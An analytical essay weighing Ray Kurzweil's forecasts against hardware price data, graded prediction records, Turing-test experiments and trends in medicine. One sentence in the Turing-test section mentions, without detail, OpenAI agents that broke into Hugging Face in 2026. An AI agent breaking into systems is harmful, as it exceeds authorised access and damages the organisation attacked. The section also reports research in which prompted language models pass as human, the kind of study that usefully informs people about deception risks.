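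From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's projections count neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Designers build AI chips for exactly those calculations, so the 4-bit and 8-bit rows already include this advantage, and they still fall short of his projections by a factor of hundreds. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it is fairer to divide the formula by 100 first, which leaves a shortfall of about 25 times, or four years. Doing the same for the 4-bit figure would count the advantage twice, and the hardware would still be three times too slow.

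### Did growth keep accelerating?

Kurzweil's formula is a double exponential, so its doubling time keeps shrinking, from about 14 months in 2000 to under 11 months today. Epoch found that the computing power a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3 years). Over the period it rose two and a half times, while the formula implies a rise of more than eight times.

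Three years is a short sample, and the growth was uneven. The figure barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison makes it hard to believe that the last eighteen months mark a return to the curve. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 of 2016, whereas the formula implies a gain of about 800 times over those nine years.

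Shorter numbers close some of that gap. The P100 worked fastest on 16-bit numbers and the GB300 works fastest on 4-bit ones, so comparing each chip at its fastest raises the gain to about 150 times. That is a doubling every 15 months, close to the rate Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000. That rate can't continue for long, because engineers can halve four bits only twice more. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts every chip at 32 bits, which excludes the gain from shorter numbers. Epoch AI put the doubling time at 2.1 years for machine-learning chips and 2.5 years for graphics chips in general.

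*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that doubling times of two to three years are a poor guide to the future. It adds a 2023 graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart and finds that the trend has persisted "essentially unabated" since 1900. The card launched at $269 and does about 22 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, or 8 × 10^13 for $1,000. The 2001 formula gives more than 10^16 for 2023. This shortfall of more than a hundredfold is easy to overlook because it takes up about a tenth of the height of a chart that covers 21 powers of ten.

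Long averages hide the slowdown in the same way. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of his 2024 book, the process Kurzweil describes has multiplied computing power by 20 quadrillion in 80 years. That is a doubling about every 18 months, and the formula gives 17 months for the same period. Most of those doublings happened before he published the formula, so they can't be used to test it. In a recent talk, Kurzweil said a new Nvidia chip does half a trillion calculations per second per dollar and presented this as the trend continuing. That figure is about a fiftieth of what his formula gives for 2024.

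Computing power per dollar is still growing exponentially, though more slowly than in 2000. Few other industries have anything like this growth, but Kurzweil's date for the singularity requires the growth rate itself to keep rising. At 49% a year, $1,000 would buy about 3 × 10^17 8-bit calculations per second in 2045. He expected 10^26 by then, which growth at this rate would not reach until the 2090s.

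### The end of Moore's law

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 because transistor parts would then be only a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits to follow, and claimed that one cubic inch of carbon nanotubes could have the computing power of a million human brains.

Moore's law slowed but continued past the deadline. The GB300 has 208 billion transistors, nearly 14 times as many as the P100 had nine years earlier (15.3 billion). Doubling every two years would have given about 23 times as many, and Nvidia reached 208 billion partly by joining two large chips in one package. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* still lists rising transistor counts among the causes of the improvement, along with better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI.

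Kurzweil was partly right that chips would be built in three dimensions. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers beside the processor, and flash memory has hundreds of layers of cells. But the processors that do the arithmetic are still mostly flat, and nanotube circuits are still confined to the laboratory. Stacking has not stopped memory from falling behind processors either. Epoch found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubles every 4.1 years, while processing speed doubles every 2.3, so fast processors increasingly have to wait for data.

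The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who keeps Kurzweil's chart up to date, describes a different succession in *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), in which the frontier of computing moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to chips specialised for neural networks. He also says the chart leaves out thousands of machines below the frontier, including everything Intel made in the previous 13 years. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), he defends tracking computation per dollar, arguing that customers buy computing speed and don't care how many transistors produce it.

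He is right about the measure, and specialised chips did keep prices falling when general-purpose ones slowed down. But these chips don't fit Kurzweil's theory well. A graphics chip is an integrated circuit made of the same silicon transistors as an Intel processor, so by Kurzweil's own classification both belong to the fifth approach. If every change of design counted as a new approach, there would always be a successor, and his claim that one will arrive in time could never be proved wrong.

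### How much computing does a brain do?

The first threshold on Kurzweil's curve was the capacity of a human brain for $1,000. In 2001 he called his estimate of that capacity "conservatively high". He halved it to 10^16 calculations per second in 2005, then cut it to about 10^14 in *The Singularity is Nearer*. He had good reason for the second cut, because the 2001 figure allowed each of the brain's 10^14 connections 200 calculations per second, but neurons fire only about once a second on average.

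The most thorough independent estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He compared four methods and consulted more than thirty experts. The method that adds up the work of neurons and their connections gave between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, a range that includes all of Kurzweil's figures. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

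The table shows when $1,000 buys each amount. The last column starts from the 8-bit figure for the end of 2025 and assumes growth of 49% a year.

| Brain capacity, in calculations per second | Whose estimate | Kurzweil's curve | At recent prices and growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Kurzweil, 2024 | 2016 | about 2025 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | late 2019 | 2030 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | late 2022 | 2036 |
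| 2 × 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2001 | late 2023 | 2038 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, top of the main range | late 2025 | 2042 |

The two cuts together move the date by only about seven years on Kurzweil's curve. At the actual rate, every factor of ten moves the date by nearly six years, and the difference between his first estimate and his latest moves it by thirteen.

Kurzweil's revised estimate of the brain's computing power also makes his forecast look more accurate than it was. He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, and by his latest estimate it did so around 2025. The dates are close only because he made the target 200 times lower, while the hardware was several hundred times weaker than his curve predicted. Computerwoche reported that the timeline he gave with his 2005 book predicted $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains by 2030. At recent growth rates,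 it would buy about nine brains' worth by his 2024 estimate and less than a tenth of one brain's worth by his 2005 estimate.

Copying a particular brain may take far more computing power than matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who put a simulation of spiking neurons at 10^18 operations per second, one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour at 10^22, and one that includes their metabolism at 10^25. They calculated in 2008 that $1 million of ordinary computers could run the simplest of these simulations in 2042 and the most detailed in 2087. It is unknown how much of this detail matters for Kurzweil's hope of transferring human minds to machines.

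### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

AI has advanced quickly even though computing has become cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil expected, in large part because buyers have spent much more on chips. According to Epoch's figures, they spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending rose sixteenfold while computing power per dollar rose two and a half times, so the computing power sold per quarter grew 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where successive multiplications add up, spending accounts for 75% of that growth.

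Kurzweil's model does include spending, as the quantity N. But he expected the world's yearly spending on computing to grow tenfold in 25 years, and spending on AI chips grew more than that in under three years. This helps his 2029 forecast, because a company that wants human-level AI doesn't need it to run on $1,000 of hardware. High spending also helped his forecast that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010. Titan, an American machine that cost about $100 million, came close to his 2001 estimate of the brain's computing power in 2012, only two years late.

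Large budgets matter most in training. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain working at Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second does about 10^24 operations by age thirty. Estimates for the largest AI training runs of 2025 exceed 10^26 operations. At the end of that year, $1,000 of chips running at their peak 8-bit speed would have needed about 18,000 years to do that much work. The price of a brain's worth of computing, which Kurzweil used to mark progress, is therefore a poor guide to when a company can afford to train a capable system.

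Spending on AI chips can't keep multiplying by 2.7 every year, because it would exceed world economic output in about 2032. After that, growth in computing would again depend on price, and the computing a dollar buys has been doubling every 1.7 years rather than every ten months. The extra spending also hasn't yet had the effect that Kurzweil's equations predict. Spending on AI chips has grown sixteenfold, but the rate of improvement hasn't grown by anything close to that. Some of the benefit may still be to come, since chips take years to design.

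The falling price of results is a better defence of Kurzweil. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, collected the prices of running language models on standard tests and found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The formula currently implies a much slower fall, by a factor of a little over two. Hardware improves by about 1.5 times a year, which can explain only a small part of the drop in cost. The rest comes from better algorithms and economic forces such as competition.

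Someone who judges progress by what machines can do, rather than by how many calculations they perform, could reasonably say that it has outrun the curve. But the finding concerns abilities that models already have. The same researchers point out that much of the progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to run, so the price of existing abilities can fall while the price of new ones rises. Kurzweil also didn't derive 2045 from the price of test scores, so a forecast based on that trend would need its own threshold and its own reason to expect the trend to last another twenty years.

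### Does enough hardware bring intelligence?

In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that hardware was the easy part. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three routes to human-level software in their argument, which are understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, and building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

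Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look reveals more variation between neurons. Better scanners wouldn't remove the difficulty. They compared the problem to simulating a bird's flight, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also discusses. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because we also need to know how the parts work together.

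In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. His best argument was that the human genome contains too little information to specify the brain's trillions of connections one by one. He said the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and only about half of that concerns the brain. The brain must therefore repeat a few basic patterns an enormous number of times, and scientists would have to understand those patterns but not every copy.

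This shows that the instructions for building a brain are short, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The brain's development also depends on a growing body to carry out those instructions and on years of experience. Allen and Greaves could accept the figure of 50 million bytes and still expect attempts to explain the adult brain to fail.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon argued that both sides were demanding more understanding than necessary. He reasoned that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it, so a good enough copy of a brain would be intelligent even if no one could explain why. He was right that understanding was unnecessary, though the systems that later proved it were not copies of brains.

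Large language models came from the approach that Allen and Greaves described as building from scratch. Engineers start with a fairly simple network, give it enormous amounts of text, and adjust its connections automatically until it predicts the text well. The idea of a neural network came from biology, but the artificial neurons are crude. In 2001 Kurzweil had praised networks that used "highly detailed models of human neurons" over mathematically simplified ones, but the simplified ones were more successful. He did better with another prediction in the same essay, that computers would read on their own and model what they had read by the second decade of this century. Language models began to do that convincingly at the very end of that decade.

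The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience. Researchers still can't explain how a human brain produces a sentence, and the effective models of the whole brain that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s did not arrive. AI advanced anyway, because training a network doesn't require an explanation of how the brain works. The code that trains a language model is short, much as Kurzweil said of the genome, but the trained network contains billions of numbers, and its makers only partly understand how it works.

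Hardware was necessary for all this but not sufficient. Adding more helped more than Allen and Greaves expected, since much of the improvement came from training larger networks on more data. But by Kurzweil's latest estimate, a desktop computer with a good graphics card already has more raw capacity than a brain. Supercomputers passed even his 2001 estimate more than a decade ago, years before any program could hold a decent conversation.

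## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have scored

Most of Kurzweil's dated claims about things other than computing prices come from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes ordinary life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in enough detail for others to check. Volunteers have graded the predictions for 2009 and 2019, and their results bear on how much to trust his predictions for 2029.

### Kurzweil's own score

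Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His admirers often repeat the combined share of the first two groups, 86%. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calling that figure "stunning". Diamandis is not a neutral judge, since he founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

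Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had told the blogger Michael Anissimov that 102 of his 108 predictions, or 94%, were correct or essentially correct. When he wrote out the full analysis of the same book, the number of predictions rose to 147 and his success rate fell to 86%.

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it missed its deadline but looked likely to come true within a year or two. He defends the label with a scene from a film he was making, in which a computer character called Ramona fails a Turing test in 2029 and passes one in 2033. In that case, Kurzweil would lose his bet with Mitch Kapor, but he thinks his vision would still have been right, because his critics expect him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

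An error of a few years matters more in a forecast made ten years ahead than in one made thirty years ahead. Kurzweil predicted, about ten years ahead, that a supercomputer would reach a certain speed by 2009. He defended the prediction by pointing out that IBM would switch on such a machine in 2012, about thirteen years after the forecast.

Without credit for the 12 late predictions, Kurzweil would still claim a score of 78%, so the score depends much more on his leniency about what the predictions meant than on his leniency about dates. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers "embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings, and he graded this correct based partly on a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to twelve,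 he counted the printer on the desk and suggested that each core of a processor could count as a separate computer.

### What the volunteers found

Kurzweil complained that critics pick out his failures and ignore the rest. He had a point, since Anissimov had challenged only seven predictions. Scoring every prediction avoids this problem, and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an attempt to do so.

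Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer graded at least ten statements and one graded all 172, giving 531 judgements in total. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They were told to consider whether it would have helped someone planning for the future in 1999, which is a harder test than whether it looks impressive in hindsight.

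In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements about 105 statements.

| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Judgements of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions split roughly evenly, with 42% on the true side and 46% on the false side. His twenty-year predictions did worse, with 24% of judgements on the true side and 67% on the false side.

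A second group graded the predictions for 2009 through the volunteering site Youtopia and was harsher. It put 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side, according to Armstrong's post *Assessing Kurzweil*. Armstrong and his co-authors give that result less weight because the exercise was neither blinded nor randomised. On any of these counts, Kurzweil's score is at most half the one he gave himself.

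Armstrong's team still thought 42% was impressive. Many of the predictions were specific, and a specific prediction about the world ten years ahead can fail in many ways. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would harvest spare computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Random guesses that specific would rarely come true, so 50% is the wrong baseline. Nobody knows the right baseline, because nobody has assessed other forecasters' predictions from 1999 in the same way.

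### Laptops, translation and virtual reality

One of Kurzweil's clear successes was his prediction that people would mainly use portable computers in 2009. He cites sales figures showing that laptops first outsold desktops worldwide in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. When he made the prediction, a typical laptop weighed seven pounds and most people worked at a desktop machine.

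He also expected that by 2009 people who spoke different languages would commonly make phone calls through translation software. In his own report he conceded that no such product was on sale in June of that year, then pointed to smartphone apps that appeared over the following months. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought that good speech recognition and everyday translation apps had arrived only in the previous few years. By that account, the prediction came true about a decade late. It was still a good prediction because, as the same reader points out, extending the translation and speech methods of 1999 would not have been enough. Neural networks had to replace them first.

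Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality scored much worse. The 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the predictions for 2019, all of them about virtual reality, and graded all five false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images, projected through displays worn on the eyes, so convincing that a caller could seem to be in the room. He had also expected a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch, and he had expected people to prefer virtual sex even when a human partner was nearby.

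The volunteers gave one of their best grades to Kurzweil's prediction that privacy would remain a major political issue, with people protecting themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made. That describes 2019 well. Only one prediction scored higher, that there would still be a human underclass. Armstrong defends this as a real prediction, since plenty of people in 1999 expected technology to bring utopia. But it gives little support to a theory of accelerating change, because it predicted that something would stay the same.

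The same commenter noticed that, in both sets, Kurzweil did fairly well on software but overestimated how much hardware and biology would change. For example, he had expected circuits made of carbon nanotubes to be widespread by 2019. Later volunteers will probably mark his medical forecasts down too. The pattern makes sense because a company can send a better program to a billion phones overnight, whereas a convincing virtual touch needs a new device, a factory to build it and customers willing to wear it.

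Whether people will adopt a technology is the hardest part to predict. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most business meetings to happen at a distance by 2019. The technology existed by then, but most people preferred to meet in person. Both predictions arguably came true a few months later, but because the pandemic closed schools and offices, not for the reason he expected.

### Why the scores differ so much

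John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, wrote the most detailed criticism of Kurzweil's record in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He mainly complains that the predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly impossible to prove wrong. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that by 2010 computers would "disappear", be small enough to embed in clothing, and write images directly onto the retina. This was false if taken literally, but it could be read loosely to mean that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did. The BlackBerry smartphone had been on sale since 2002, and Rennie points out that on the loose reading the computer had already disappeared when Kurzweil gave the talk.

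Kurzweil switches between literal and loose readings of his predictions. He defended his claim about displays that project images onto the eye by arguing that he had never said they would be common. But he defended his claims about "personal computers" by reading the term more broadly than usual, to include music players and cameras. Either approach would be fair if he used it throughout, but choosing whichever one makes a prediction count as correct guarantees a high score.

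Rennie also questions how original Kurzweil's successful predictions were. Admirers credit him with foreseeing the public internet in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and chat with strangers over the telephone network.

This criticism is only half convincing. Rennie takes his Minitel figures from a 1987 article in *The New York Times*, which began by reporting that the vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory" in the United States. If well-informed people had dismissed the idea, Kurzweil deserves credit for saying that it would succeed. The criticism works better against his 2005 talk, because an audience that already carried phones learned very little from a five-year forecast of more and smaller ones. Ideally, a score would give more credit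 for predictions that seemed less likely at the time, but none of the published scores does so.

Splitting predictions into separately scored claims causes more trouble. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. That gives Kurzweil one success out of two, although the second half was true only because intelligent roads never arrived.

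Counting whole paragraphs would be unfair in the other direction, because a forecaster who is usually right would still fail if every part had to be true. A prediction with four independent parts, each with an 80% chance of being right, has only a 41% chance of being entirely right. One commenter who graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions this way gave him 10% to 20%, whereas Armstrong had given him at least 50%.

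Many of the predictions also depend on each other. The five unanimous failures for 2019 all required convincing virtual reality, so all five were bound to fail without it. If Kurzweil had written one sentence about virtual reality and five about encryption, he would have scored higher without understanding the future any better. The list of 105 statements may contain only a few dozen independent predictions.

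Kurzweil could fairly object that some volunteers didn't know what was on the market. His report cites real but obscure products, and a grader who had never heard of them might mark a true statement false. Commenters raised this possibility in 2013 and suggested showing graders his evidence to see whether they changed their minds, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Still, the volunteers' scores deserve more trust than Kurzweil's own. The volunteers had no reputation at stake, and they came largely from LessWrong, a forum whose members tend to take the singularity seriously.

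### Were the misses only late?

The most common defence of Kurzweil is that he is right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, makes this case. It says Armstrong's second assessment found that many of the 2009 predictions that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020. Armstrong only suggested this, and his volunteers didn't regrade the 2009 predictions.

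The claim is plausible anyway. Translation apps fit it, as do the wireless earphones, smart watches and voice assistants people now use every day. But most of Kurzweil's predictions say that some technology will exist or be common, and such statements rarely become false once they are true. Given enough time and no disaster, almost any list of them will score better. That a prediction eventually comes true is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind it.

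It is even weaker when the theory is about timing, and Kurzweil developed his theory to time his own inventions. Rennie accepts that purpose and observes that anyone who had used Kurzweil's dates to decide when to enter self-driving cars or live speech translation could have been in trouble.

There are at least two ways to project the delay in Kurzweil's past predictions onto his remaining ones. If he is always about ten years too early, human-level AI will arrive around 2039 and the singularity around 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, his 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 moves to 2059, and his 2005 forecast of the singularity in 2045 moves to 2085. One reader of Armstrong's second assessment gave the first pattern a 15% chance of being right and the second 25%, leaving a 60% chance that neither is.

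AI may not fit either pattern. Kurzweil predicted in his 1990 book that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. His record is better on machine intelligence than on wearable displays, and applying one average delay to all his predictions would hide that difference.

### What a good score would say about the law

Armstrong's team treated the 42% as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential trends in computing, but not for his personal judgement, because he had scored his own predictions much higher than the team did. A forecaster who finds himself almost always right has no reason to correct his mistakes, so they advised paying more attention to his model than to his judgement.

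Armstrong and colleagues tested the law of accelerating returns separately, by imagining small changes to history and asking whether the law would still hold. A meteor or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have begun a small industrial revolution, or a second and deadlier Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. If any of these was possible, the timing of progress depended on accidents rather than a law. They concluded that the broad law is "best seen as a literary device". The narrower trend in computing passed their test, because they could think of few plausible events in the past fifty years that would have stopped it while leaving technological civilisation intact.

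Kurzweil's reply is that a meteor might delay everything by ten million years without changing the shape of the curve, which is what the law describes. If so, the law could still describe how progress tends to speed up, but it couldn't be used to predict when the next stage will come, because it allows for delays of any length.

The scores don't support the stronger part of Kurzweil's theory, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Over ten years, ordinary exponential growth and double exponential growth lead to much the same products. Someone in 1999 who expected chips to keep improving at the usual rate could have predicted thinner laptops and music players without moving parts. The two theories' predictions differ more over longer periods, and there the evidence is against him. Computing power per dollar kept up with his formula until about 2010 and then fell behind, and his predictions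 for 2019 scored much worse than those for 2009. Longer forecasts usually do worse under any theory, so the drop in scores adds only a little to the evidence from hardware prices.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Unlike the others, the forecast for 2029 has rules that an opponent, Kapor, agreed to in advance. Kurzweil (2002) published the terms in *A wager on the Turing test*. He wins if a computer passes the test before the end of 2029, and Kapor wins if none does. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

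A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take one seat or name someone to take it, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The committee then picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete against the computer to seem human. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Everyone may invent a life story, but judges and foils may not use AI assistance.

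The computer has to succeed in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking is the harder part, and even a machine that nobody could tell from a person might fail it. If the judges ranked at random, the computer would pass only somewhat more than half of the trials. Each session has at least three trials, and Kurzweil and Kapor didn't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee may have to decide.

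Kurzweil has been stricter than many journalists about claims that a machine has passed the Turing test. In 2014, the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and shaky English excused its mistakes. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the program, found it lacking and published the transcript. He didn't claim the money, and he expected a long period of dubious announcements.

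### Have language models passed?

The most serious claim since then comes from Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego. In their 2025 experiment, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was which. The best program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators picked it as the human in 76% of games with participants from an online panel and in 69% of games with students.

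The two researchers later extended the game to 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which passed as the human in 59% of games. Meta's older Llama 3.1 did so in 56%. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt such models to be indistinguishable from people, and warns that strangers online may not be what they seem.

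In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues got the opposite result. They followed Alan Turing's 1950 description as closely as they could and set no time limit. Interrogators at a New Zealand university talked to a student and to GPT-4-Turbo, and 36 of 37 correctly identified the program. The researchers also ran Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 interrogators were right.

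| Test | Length | Program | How often it passed as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes, shared between two conversations | GPT-4.5 | 69% to 76% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer version | 15 minutes, shared | GPT-5 | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit, about 14 minutes on average | GPT-4-Turbo | 3% |
| The Kapor bet | 2 hours with each candidate | Not yet chosen | Must fool two of three judges and match or outrank two of three people |

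Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes, but their own data give this little support. Interrogators who took longer were no more accurate than those who decided quickly, and the average game was about as long as the extended version in which GPT-5 succeeded.

The choice of model and instructions probably mattered more. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and the researchers told it to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", which is not how most students chat. They suggest their result may apply to other language models because progress has become incremental, but the results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 make that hard to believe.

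None of these experiments satisfies the bet. In the 15-minute version, an interrogator had about seven minutes for each conversation, while Kapor's judges will have two hours. In that time a judge can return to an earlier topic, check whether a life story is consistent, or teach the candidate a new game and see how well it learns. The interrogators were ordinary volunteers, while the committee can choose judges who know the typical weaknesses of language models. The program faced one human rival at a time, so no experiment has tested how it would rank against three people.

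The results still count in Kurzweil's favour. When he made the bet, no program could hold a convincing conversation for even a few minutes. Turing said in 1952 that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed. To meet the terms of the bet, today's programs would have to pass in a longer conversation with better judges, and newer models than those in the table already exist.

### Where the 2029 forecast stands

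Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win his bet. Their combined forecast, made on the bet's exact terms, gives a computer an 85% chance of passing the Turing test in time (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

That may be too high. Metaculus also has a question on when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which sounds much like the bet. The median answer was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That median implies that the chance of success by the end of 2029 can't be much above half. The two questions have different terms and attract different forecasters, but it's hard to see why the bet should be so much easier. Kurzweil also can't win unless a capable model takes the test, and someone has to organise and pay for any session held before the final one.

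Predictions about human-level AI in general are harder to compare, because people define it differently. Demis Hassabis forecasts AGI within four years, meaning a system with much broader abilities than conversation, while Toby Walsh predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence between 2046 and 2056. Metaculus users put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Kurzweil complained in 2010 that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, and by that measure opinion has moved a long way towards him.

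Opinion is a poor guide to when AI will arrive, though. Armstrong and colleagues reviewed decades of predictions and found that the dates varied widely, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and amateurs. A new consensus around 2030 might reflect better evidence, or only excitement about a few remarkable years.

Passing the test also wouldn't settle whether machines had reached the human level. The experiments so far cast some doubt on Kurzweil's view that only a program with a command of language and common sense could pass. In the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 beat chance with both groups of participants only when the researchers gave it a personality. The personality didn't make it more intelligent, so much of the skill they measured was acting.

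A machine could also fail the Turing test while doing most intellectual work better than people, because it answered too quickly, knew too much, or had been trained never to claim to be human. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were doing difficult technical work, and whether anyone took them for people made no difference to the result. Kapor could therefore win the bet even if the world looks much as Kurzweil predicted.

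## Has progress sped up outside computing?

Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns to technology in general, so its effects should appear in transport, medicine and the economy as well as in chips. The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and thought they did not appear outside computing. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* because he felt it already contained the analysis needed in today's debate about AI and economic growth.

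Quiggin's best example was his own copy of Kurzweil's book, which took six weeks to arrive from the American publisher, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring a book to his great-grandfather. Anyone with an internet connection, by contrast, could download shelves of books in minutes. Quiggin added that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, and often travelled more slowly. In an earlier post, *Singularity review repost* (2012), he pointed out that a haircut took as long as it had a century before.

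He thought nothing in recent biotechnology matched penicillin or the contraceptive pill. He left that sentence unchanged in 2026, although in 2020 companies had developed and tested effective Covid vaccines in under a year. His wider point still holds, because a few quick successes don't amount to a general acceleration.

### When a field becomes an information technology

Kurzweil answers that slow fields will speed up once they become information technologies, whose products engineers can treat as data and design on computers. In *Reinventing humanity*, he expected nanotechnology to make almost any physical product on demand. If people could assemble goods wherever they wanted them, slow ships and lorries would hardly matter. Quiggin replied that two decades of work on building things atom by atom had produced almost nothing visible, and that "nanotechnology" had become a name for ordinary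 chips with very small parts.

Biology is a better case for Kurzweil. The project that sequenced the first human genome cost about $3 billion, and a laboratory can now sequence one for less than $1,000. In 2022 Google DeepMind released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. Determining that many structures by experiment would have taken laboratories centuries.

Drug development has not sped up in the same way. Jack Scannell and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. The decline ended around 2010, but efficiency has not since improved nearly as fast as sequencing costs fell. Cheap sequencing helps researchers choose what to test, but patients still have to take a drug for months or years before anyone knows whether it works.

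### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil's boldest forecast outside computing is that people will reach longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy every year. In 2024 he said medicine was already adding about four months a year. He expected it to add a full year between 2029 and the early 2030s, at first for people who looked after their health diligently.

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, or rises about 9% with each year of age. To keep that risk constant as a person ages, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by about 8% a year. Death rates in rich countries have usually fallen by 1% or 2% a year.

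In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues analysed death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy at birth rose by about six and a half years over the period, or less than three months a year, and the gains had slowed. The researchers concluded that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing itself.

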